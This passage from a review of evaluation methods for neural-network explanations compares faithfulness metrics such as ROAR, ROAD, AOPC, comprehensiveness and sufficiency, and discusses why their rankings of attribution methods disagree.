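*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that retraining also creates a new problem, because the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good explanation marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, so the retrained network can answer correctly by locating the hole.

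In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network was given only the masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an explanation selected. With masks from one explanation method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

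They express the problem with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test ought to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third offsets the second if the filled image hides the mask. When every hole has the same colour, the network can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts fully toward the result.

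ROAD (remove and debias) makes removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four adjacent pixels each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues then ranked eight explanation methods under different versions of the test. Removing the most important pixels first should do great damage, and removing the least important first should do little, so both orders ought to favour the same methods. These are the rank correlations between versions:

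| Versions compared | One fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first produced unrelated rankings of explanation methods. Changing the fill eliminated most of that disagreement and made retraining the model nearly irrelevant, so ROAD skips retraining. This cut the time to score one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

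Better agreement makes the test more reliable, but two versions can also agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. Some bias of this kind seems likely because a network, or an average of neighbours, can recover an isolated missing pixel but not the middle of a large hole. Removing the pixels an explanation marks will then do more damage if they form solid regions than if they are scattered, regardless of which pixels the network used.

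### Removing part of a word

For text, which has no neighbouring pixels to average, soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency mask part of each word's embedding (the vector that represents it) instead of deleting whole words. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) uses them alongside the ordinary versions and describes the masked share as proportional to the word's importance. For soft comprehensiveness, a word with an importance of 0.7 would lose about 70% of its vector, and one with 0.1 about 10%.

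Partly masking each word's vector according to its attribution removes the need to choose how many words to delete, and it keeps some trace of every word in the input. But the model never saw partly masked vectors in training either. The score also depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order, so the rule that converts raw attributions into shares between 0 and 1 can change the result.

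### Was ROAR's verdict a mistake?

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) re-examines ROAR's finding that popular explanation methods do worse than chance. It attributes this result to the test's assumption that an image should contain almost no information about its class once the features most important to the model are removed. A model doesn't have to use every informative feature, so a network trained on the remaining features can do well even if the explanation was correct.

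One criticism of ROAR, called the sign issue, concerns features with negative attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so those with large negative attributions remain longest, even though they can be highly informative. Suppose a classifier chooses between "kite" and "parachute", and a patch showing part of a kite raises both logits but raises the parachute logit more. The patch then lowers the probability of "kite" and gets a negative attribution. ROAR leaves the patch in place, and a network retrained on the altered images can learn to recognise kites from it.

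Results from Hooker and colleagues partly support this diagnosis. Squaring the attributions before ranking them, which discards the sign, moved the three basic methods from below the random control to slightly above it. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad still did far better, so the sign can't explain the whole result.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which is brief further training of the original network. The version that needs the least compute adjusts only the final layer, uses a tenth of the training images, and is about a hundred times faster than retraining from scratch. It also stays closer to the model under study because the hidden layers don't change.

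A companion test removes the features with the largest attributions, regardless of sign. The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves, in points of accuracy, so a random ranking should get about zero:

| Network and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
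| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated gradients scores best on the first four networks, and Cai and colleagues treat this as evidence for the test because they expected it on theoretical grounds. On SwinT, a transformer, integrated gradients is barely better than chance, and they attribute this to the explanation method rather than the test. They suggest that the gradients may be saturated along most of the path from the blank image to the real one, or that contributions cancel. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², for example, integrated gradients assigns zero to both features at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), although changing either one would change the output. Adding noise to the points along the path raised the SwinT score to 30.1, which is consistent with both suggestions.

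They may well be right on both counts, but the argument is close to circular. They validate the test by checking that it gives the expected ranking, then use its results to reject the expectation. Removed pixels are also set to the same baseline value that integrated gradients uses, which probably helps that method.

The mask still leaks information about the class when features are kept instead of removed, but a mask whose outline reveals the class now raises an explanation's score instead of lowering it. Freezing the hidden layers should limit how much the network can learn from such outlines. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping features and retraining, but this distinguished methods much less clearly because all the methods led to similar accuracy.

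### Borrowing values from an adversarial copy

A constant fill can look strange, and a good interpolation can restore the information that the test was supposed to remove. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, instead take replacement values from an adversarial copy of each input, altered to mislead the model. They make the copy in ten steps, each moving every value in the direction that increases the model's error while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. They set that distance so that accuracy on the complete adversarial copies falls to roughly chance.

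AIM removes a feature by replacing its value with the one from the adversarial version of the input, leaving the rest unchanged. It runs through the features twice, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, divided by the accuracy lost when every feature has been replaced.

A random attribution contains no information about the model, so its two curves should coincide and its score should be zero. Hsieh and colleagues use this to test the removal operators themselves, on three datasets each of images, sounds and EEG recordings (electrical activity measured on the scalp). These are the average scores of random attributions:

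| Data | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Sound, as a waveform | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Sound, as a spectrogram | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| EEG, by electrode | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG, by time | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| EEG, by frequency | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

AIM is the only operator with which random attributions score near zero throughout. Its advantage over replacing features with zeros comes entirely from EEG. On images and sound, random attributions score no higher with zeros than with AIM.

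The choice of operator matters much more for real explanations. On spectrograms, which show how much of each frequency a sound contains over time, the plain gradient was the best of ten methods with interpolation, scoring 0.657. With the same explanations and networks, it scored 0.267 with zeros and 0.003 with adversarial values, the latter hardly more than a random attribution.

AIM also gave the most consistent rankings between the two removal orders in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. Hsieh and colleagues caution that a biased removal operator can also be consistent.

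Their test may also be biased. AIM finds adversarial values by following the model's gradients in small steps, so it measures sensitivity to small adversarial changes and is likely to favour explanations that measure the same thing. In all five sound and EEG settings, some form of the plain gradient scored best under AIM, sometimes squared or without its sign. When zeros replaced the removed features, a version of integrated gradients scored best in three of the five. Hsieh and colleagues did not test language models or cases with a known correct explanation, so it is not yet known which operator gave the top score to the right explanation.

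### Four fill values and three fake explanations

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, varied only the values that replace the missing pixels. They scored nine explanation methods and three dummy methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing those pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random value. They compared how each faithfulness metric ranked the methods with each replacement.

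Selectivity was the only one of the six metrics that ranked explanation methods in much the same order whatever the fill, with rank correlations above 0.85. It removes square patches. Pixel Flipping follows the same idea but removes pixels without regard to patches, and some of its correlations between fills were below 0.2. Two papers could therefore recommend different explanation methods only because one used black pixels and the other used white. Stassin and colleagues advise authors to report results for several fills.

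The three dummies were random noise, an edge detector and a smooth blob fixed at the centre of the image. None of them uses the network, so Stassin and colleagues expected a sound faithfulness metric to rank all three near the bottom. No metric did so on every network and dataset. One metric ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another. Selectivity, the stable metric, gave random noise a good rank on ResNet-50, so a metric can be stable without being valid.

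Expecting every dummy explanation to rank worst is a little too strict. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central blob may cover what the network used more often than a poor explanation method does. Random noise doesn't have this advantage, so it should still rank worst.

### Circuits have the same problem

The removal operator also matters when researchers remove parts of the network instead of parts of the input. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. To test one, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the network still performs the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the choices this involves and finds that seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

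Their main case is a circuit in GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". Faithfulness here is the gap between the logits of the two names when only the circuit is working, as a percentage of the gap in the full network. The circuit's discoverers reported 87%. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

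- Disabling individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. With the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the discoverers' hypothesis.
- Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average over many sentences.
- Disabling components at every word position, instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them, also lowered the scores.

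The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full network's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit's discoverers averaged the gaps first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by calculating the percentages first. Some individual sentences also had large errors despite a good average, with a few scoring tens of thousands of percent.

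None of this shows which circuit is correct, so Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that builds transformers from known programs. One of its models computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in this model carries only information about position. Replacing its activations with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. The circuit can omit the connection if its activations are instead replaced with those from another text, because the information about each position is the same in every text.

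An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model, and all three appeared to make mistakes. The algorithms replaced activations with those from other texts, but the study graded them against the correct circuit for replacement with zeros. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on individual connections and graded all three against the correct circuit for replacement with activations from other texts. All three then recovered it perfectly.

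Each circuit is correct for a different task, since only one of them includes working out the position. Similarly, in the sentence about John and Mary, replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences tests only how the network chooses between the names.

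## Do the metrics agree with one another?

Changing only the fill colour can change how a metric ranks explanation methods. Different metrics also vary in which features they test and how they combine the model's outputs, so two metrics will probably disagree more often than two versions of the same metric. Researchers have checked this by scoring the same explanations with several metrics and comparing the rankings.

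### Five maps for one small network

Tomsett and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions on 10,000 test images with four methods: gradient size, gradient multiplied by input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes credit for the output back through the network layer by layer. They added an edge detector as a control. They scored the maps with AOPC, removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. They also used single-feature faithfulness, the correlation between attributions and the effects of removing single pixels.

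To measure how consistently a metric ranks the maps from one image to the next, they used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. For example, suppose one image ranks three methods 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, so their average, Dₒ, is 0.67. The average squared difference across all pairs of the six ranks, Dₑ, is 1.6. Alpha is then 1 − 0.67/1.6 = 0.58. Researchers often call ratings unreliable if alpha is below 0.65, as it is here after a single swap.

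No metric reached it. These are the values for AOPC after 100 removals and for single-feature faithfulness:

| Metric and fill | Alpha with the edge detector | Alpha without it |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first, average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, average colour | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, random colours | 0.28 | 0.28 |
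| Single-feature faithfulness, average colour | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Single-feature faithfulness, random colours | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest value, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked near the bottom on most images and so made the rankings look more consistent.

When alpha is low, average scores are an unreliable guide to how methods will do on a single future image, but they can still reliably predict averages over many images. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that they are unreliable for future images in general, which is too pessimistic. With thousands of images and no ties, alpha nearly equals the average rank correlation between two images' rankings, and averaging over m images raises the reliability to about mα / (1 + (m − 1)α). Even with an alpha of 0.13, an average over 100 images would have a reliability of 0.94. The confidence intervals around Tomsett and colleagues'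 average AOPC scores were also very narrow. A low alpha therefore matters most to someone who needs the right explanation of one decision.

The averages had a different problem. Their ranking of the methods reversed when the removal order changed. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP did best if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input came last. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, even though the edge detector ignores the network and the test is meant to measure faithfulness to it.

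Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that edge-like maps give low relevance to large patches of plain colour, and painting over part of a plain patch removes little information. The other is that SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input produce negative attributions, so removing the "least relevant" pixels first means removing the strongest evidence against the predicted class. Both methods did worse than a random order on this test. The network gave 59% of the images a confidence above 0.99, so removing such evidence could hardly raise their scores. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods beat the random order.

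Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics' scores across images, one explanation method at a time. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a low AOPC is better, so a negative correlation with that score means the metrics agree. For SHAP, the two AOPC scores had a correlation of 0.77, so SHAP tended to do badly in one order on the same images where it did well in the other. This is probably because the model's confidence in some predictions falls whichever pixels are removed. Single-feature faithfulness had correlations of −0.09 to −0.22 with the least-relevant-first score, which is weak agreement, although the paper counts it as inconsistency.

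They present all this as an illustration of what can go wrong, since they tested only one network on one task.

### More methods, more data

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended the analysis to 14 explanation methods, eight image datasets and more metrics. They confirmed that different metrics seem to measure different things, and found that results on one dataset do not necessarily carry over to another.

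They also sort the metrics by the part of the map each one tests, which accounts for some of the disagreement. Removing the most relevant pixels first tests the top of the ranking, removing the least relevant first tests the bottom, and sensitivity-n and infidelity test the whole map. The CIFAR-10 experiment removed the top 100 of 1,024 pixels in one test and the bottom 100 in the other, so the two tests had no pixels in common, and an explanation could be right about one group and wrong about the other.

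Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested tabular data, such as census and credit records. They took five datasets and trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. They then explained the predictions with integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP, each with four choices of baseline, and added random explanations as a control. They ranked the results with three metrics:

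- PGI, which adds noise to the top-ranked features.
- Ablation, which alters features in order of importance and measures how far the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance, which treats a method's explanations for a whole dataset as a cloud of points and compares the cloud's shape with the shapes that other methods produce. The method with the smallest average distance to the others wins.

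On all five datasets, PGI and ablation gave the same top three combinations of method and baseline, in the same order, though they differed further down the rankings. This is more agreement than Barr and colleagues suggest when they report "little consensus" among the rankings and call that a wake-up call for the field. Bottleneck distance gave different winners, but it measures how closely an explanation resembles the others, not whether it matches the model. As Barr and colleagues point out, a bad explanation will probably win on this metric if most of the candidates are bad.

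PGI's rankings also changed with its settings. On a dataset of spam emails, the best baseline for integrated gradients changed after 11 features were altered and again after 41. With one type of noise, a random explanation scored better than one of the real ones.

### Rankings that change with the network

Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, kept the metric fixed and varied everything around it. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight explanation methods, six convolutional networks and four image datasets. Counting both removal orders, it has 26 test cases, and each one ranks the eight methods. They compared the rankings for three of the networks on three of the datasets and called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong:

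| What changed between the two rankings | Pairs with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

For example, LRP, another method that passes credit back through the layers, did worst of all on Inception-v4 with ImageNet photographs but much better on two other networks with the same photographs.

A correlation of 0.8 is a demanding standard for eight methods. If the best method drops to fifth place and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, which fills missing pixels from their neighbours, on four cases and again found no strong correlations. But the two removal orders had not agreed that closely in the original ROAD experiments either.

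The rankings were much more stable within a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18, trained on satellite images, after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. The ranking after 200 passes was almost the same as those after 100 and 150, and differed slightly more from the one after 50. Rankings dominated by random error would have changed between these saved copies too, so the changes between networks probably reflect something systematic. The metric may have a bias that depends on the network, or some methods may really explain some networks better than others.

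Duan and colleagues deal with the inconsistency by combining all 26 rankings into one. For each pair of methods, they count how often one beats the other, convert that proportion P into log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), and find scores whose differences match these values. The gradient multiplied by the input came first with 2.32, and integrated gradients came second with 2.07. That gap corresponds to the first method beating the second in only 56% of cases. The gradient multiplied by the input also came last in one of the CIFAR-10 tests. A combined ranking is useful to someone who needs a default method for an unfamiliar network, but it doesn't show which of the conflicting tests was right.

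### Where metrics do agree

The best evidence of agreement comes from *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which scored 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics, on eight datasets and four models, and computed rank correlations between the metrics. The models read scanned documents, using the text, its position on the page and sometimes the image. They classified documents, labeled the entries on forms and receipts, and answered questions.

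AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and two related scores all correlated strongly with one another. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with them, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the others.

Those two metrics failed because they hardly distinguished the methods, and a metric that gives every method the same score can't correlate with anything. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's output changes steadily in the expected direction as features change in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. One small deviation anywhere in the sequence produces a 0, so most explanations got a 0. Infidelity, in a version that adds noise to the whole input, gave nearly the same value to every method except the two that use attention weights. Saifullah and colleagues call both metrics unsuitable for their setting, but their result does not rule out other versions of infidelity,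 such as those that blank out patches.

Several features of the design probably helped the remaining metrics agree:

- Saifullah and colleagues grouped the inputs into whole words and image patches, so each removal took away something meaningful.
- They tried several fills for each type of input and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least when they removed features at random.
- They used the same fills and the same groups to produce the explanations and to score them.
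- Some of the metrics overlap by definition. One of the related scores is the area between the curves for the two removal orders, so it contains much of the same information as AOPC.

Gevaert and colleagues describe a case where two metrics overlap completely. Inserting the most relevant pixels first is the same test as deleting the least relevant pixels first, if the test continues to the last pixel.

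The shared fills also make the top result harder to interpret. Occlusion ranked best on faithfulness, but it produces explanations by covering parts of the input and recording the change in output, which is much the same as what the metrics do. This resemblance can't account for the whole ranking, because raw attention weights came second and involve no removal.

### No correlation from one example to the next

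In his master's thesis, *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) got nearly the opposite result. He studied a model that answers a question about an image and then writes a sentence explaining its answer. He used integrated gradients to find which parts of the question and image influenced the answer and which influenced the sentence. Ambsdorf reasoned that a faithful sentence should draw on the same inputs as the answer, so he used the cosine similarity between the two attributions as one faithfulness score. He also adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency to such sentences and expected all three scores to agree.

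The metrics did not agree. On every model and dataset, the correlations across examples between the similarity score and the other two metrics were below 0.2. For the standard model on one dataset, the correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the text was 0.007.

Ambsdorf also altered the model in ways that should have changed its faithfulness. In the standard version, the part that writes the sentence receives the question and the answer as well as internal features from the part that chose the answer. One variant receives only those features, so its sentences should be the most faithful. Another receives everything except those features and has to make up a justification, so its sentences should be the least faithful. These are the scores for the text input on a task that asks whether a sentence fits a picture:

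| Version | Attribution similarity (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Only the internal features | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| No internal features | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The similarity score ranks the versions in the expected order, but the version that should be the least faithful has the best sufficiency score. On the other dataset, the similarity score does not give the expected order either. All three scores also depend on integrated gradients correctly identifying what influenced the model.

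Metrics can agree about methods, as in *DocXEval*, and still be uncorrelated across the examples for any one method. Suppose a good method averages 0.8 on each of two metrics and a bad one averages 0.2, and scores vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between the metrics is 0 within each method but 0.9 when the methods are pooled, because nearly all the pooled variation comes from the difference between the methods. A study that includes some very poor explanations will therefore tend to report that its metrics agree.

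### Different claims about the same prediction

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement is to be expected. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and some input, each metric prefers a different one of two explanations. They prove this for infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the four-feature model described earlier. It gives an output of 1 when all four features are present, and each of these three explanations wins on one metric:

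| Attributions for x₁ to x₄ | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| (0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | x₂, x₃ | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| (0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15) | x₃, x₄ | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The infidelity test here removes one feature at a time, and the attributions in the top row equal the effects of those removals. Removing x₃ alone lowers the output by 0.10, and removing x₄ alone lowers it by 0.05. Removing both lowers it by 0.95, because each can largely make up for the loss of the other. Comprehensiveness removes both together, so it captures this joint effect, which the infidelity test misses. The proof needs only one such case, so it does not show how often reversals happen in practice.

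To show where metrics differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form, which they call a faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of e = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which changed inputs to compare with the original, and ω is one such comparison. The rule ℓ determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and 𝒜 combines the results into one number. They rewrite eight metrics this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Here are five of the eight:

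| Metric | Comparison (ν) | What counts in favour (ℓ) | Combination (𝒜) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of n features | The summed attributions track the drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | The score falls | Single result |
| AOPC | Remove the top-ranked features, in growing sets | The score falls | Average |
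| Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | The score stays high | Single result |

AOPC and comprehensiveness differ only in the comparisons they make. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the features in a rationale, while sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to produce it. A rationale can be read as either claim. In the OR model from earlier, a rationale that names just one feature is correct only as a claim about what is enough. An attribution can also be read in several ways: as a prediction of how much the score will change, as a ranking of the features, or just as a way to pick out the top few.

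On this view, a metric can be right or wrong only for a particular use. Shanklin and colleagues apply the idea to the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the stated reasons with a version of SHAP that divides the gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among the factors in the application. The purpose of the notice helps settle who the reference should be. It explains why the applicant was refused rather than approved, and one of the two example methods in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. A reference close to the threshold therefore fits better than the one in the bank's illustration, which is at the 75th percentile, in the favourable direction, on every measure.

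The purpose of the notice does not settle how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. SHAP assigns 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails when two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one of them changes nothing, so neither would appear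 on the notice.

### Or is it measurement error?

The rival view is that the metrics are imperfect measurements of a single quantity. If so, researchers should reduce the errors in each metric and average the results. Duan and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that a more diverse set of test cases will partly offset the bias from removing pixels.

Shanklin and colleagues reply that their functional reproduces each metric's ranking exactly, so the metrics differ in what they define, not in how accurately they are computed. That argument seems too quick, because metrics with different formulas can still have a common target. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electronic one measures resistance, but both indicate temperature, and when the readings differ we look for an error. The functional also covers only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs on different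 inputs. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the computation inside the network would reject the concept of faithfulness behind all eight metrics, a possibility that Shanklin and colleagues recognise but set aside.

If the metrics disagree because of error, the disagreement should shrink as evaluators draw more samples and use removal operators that disturb the model less. This happened with ROAD, where a better fill removed much of the disagreement between the two removal orders, although what the two tests measured had not changed. If a correlation is low only because both metrics are noisy, dividing it by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the metrics' reliabilities, corrects for the noise. An observed correlation of 0.3 between two metrics with reliabilities of 0.3 would become 1. Ambsdorf's correlation of 0.007 would rise only to 0.07 even if both reliabilities were as low as 0.1.

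If the metrics test different claims, disagreement should remain when there is no noise at all, as it does in the four-feature model. Each metric should also be best at predicting what its own claim implies, such as which single correction would get a loan approved. And the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency should depend on interactions between features. Let s(blank) be the model's score when every feature is missing. Adding the two metrics for a rationale R and subtracting the total drop gives

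comprehensiveness + sufficiency − [s(x) − s(blank)] = s(x) − s(x without R) − s(R alone) + s(blank)

The right-hand side measures the interaction between R and the rest of the input. If it is zero for every rationale, the two metrics add up to the same total for that input. Raising comprehensiveness then lowers sufficiency by the same amount, so the metrics rank all rationales identically. If they rank two rationales for the same input differently, the difference therefore comes from interactions, at least as the model responds to the chosen fill. An evaluator can check this by running the model once more, on the blank input.

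But the total drop varies from one input to another, so the two metrics can be uncorrelated across examples even in a model with no interactions. Ambsdorf's correlations therefore do not show how often comprehensiveness and sufficiency would rank explanations of the same answer differently. Measuring that would require scoring several explanations of each answer on both metrics and counting the pairs ranked in opposite order.

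## Can the metrics tell a correct explanation from a wrong one?

To find out which of two disagreeing metrics is right, researchers need pairs of explanations in which one is better, so that they can check whether each metric rates it as better. The weakest assumption about which is better is that a real explanation method beats random numbers. A stronger one is that damaging the input, the network or the explanation should change the score predictably. The strongest is that researchers know the correct explanation because they built the model or its training data themselves.

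### Beating random numbers

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example of two metrics in conflict. They explained a classifier's output for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" with four methods. LIME came last on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many words one must delete to change the label. A method that omits one word at a time got the opposite result. To decide which metrics to trust, they defined diagnosticity:

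D(F) = P(metric F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

They could not be certain which of two explanations was more faithful, so they used pairs in which one very probably was. In each pair, explanation u came from LIME, word omission, input gradients or integrated gradients, and explanation v gave each word a random number between 0 and 1. They prove that if u is more faithful than v with probability above 1 − ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

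Chance performance is 0.5 for a metric that never gives both explanations the same score. But ties count as failures, so a metric can fall far below 0.5 without ever giving the random explanation the higher score. A metric that ties on 80% of pairs and performs at chance on the rest gets 0.1.

Chan and colleagues drew 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers. These are the average diagnosticities, with the average number of times the model has to run to score one explanation:

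| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.767 | 0.755 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 0.736 | 0.751 | 5 |
| Correlation with the score as words are added | 0.733 | 0.749 | 87 |
| Correlation with the score after removing words | 0.669 | 0.710 | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 0.676 | 0.640 | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 0.081 | 0.105 | 1 |

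Comprehensiveness did best on both classifiers. Sufficiency beat the next metric by a margin small enough to be chance, but it needs far fewer runs. The very low figures in the last row come mostly from ties, because removing one word rarely changes the label.

Comprehensiveness did much worse in Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. They introduced the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency described earlier. A random draw decides whether to keep each number in a word's vector, with a probability set by the word's attribution. These are the average diagnosticities over five explanation methods and four datasets:

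| Metric | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions are better, but only soft comprehensiveness is above chance. Its average ranged from 0.406 to 0.649 across the four datasets, and each soft metric did worse than its ordinary version on one of them.

With BERT as the classifier on the same film-review dataset, ordinary comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.75 in the earlier study and 0.41 in Zhao and Aletras's. The earlier study included LIME and word omission, which remove words to find the important ones, much as comprehensiveness does. Zhao and Aletras used only attention and gradient-based methods. They also counted any rise in the model's score as a drop of zero, so two explanations that both raised it would tie. A diagnosticity score therefore depends on the explanation methods and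 the handling of ties as well as on the metric.

The soft metrics may also favor explanations that give every word high importance. Suppose an explanation gives every word an importance of 0.9. Soft comprehensiveness then erases about 90% of each vector, and soft sufficiency keeps about 90%. For a random explanation, with an average importance of 0.5, both figures are about 50%. The constant explanation would therefore usually score higher on both metrics, although it doesn't show which words matter. This may have happened in one published example, where integrated gradients gave the words of a sports report nearly equal importance and got soft scores of 0.997 and 0.962, against 0.003 and 0.315 for random numbers.

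Zhao and Aletras also found that the ordinary metrics generally get worse at separating real explanations from random ones as rationales get longer, because a long random selection will include enough of the important words. But the scores rise with length, so choosing the length with the highest comprehensiveness may make the metric less informative.

### Why beating random is an easy test

A metric can score real explanations above random ones without measuring faithfulness. Zhao and Aletras noticed that explanation methods tend to select adjectives in film reviews. A metric that counted the adjectives among the top-ranked words would therefore tend to score real explanations higher, without running the model.

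People who use metrics also want to know whether LIME or integrated gradients is more faithful to their model, and they rarely need to choose between an explanation method and random numbers. A diagnosticity of 0.77 against random numbers does not show that comprehensiveness can be used to compare the two methods.

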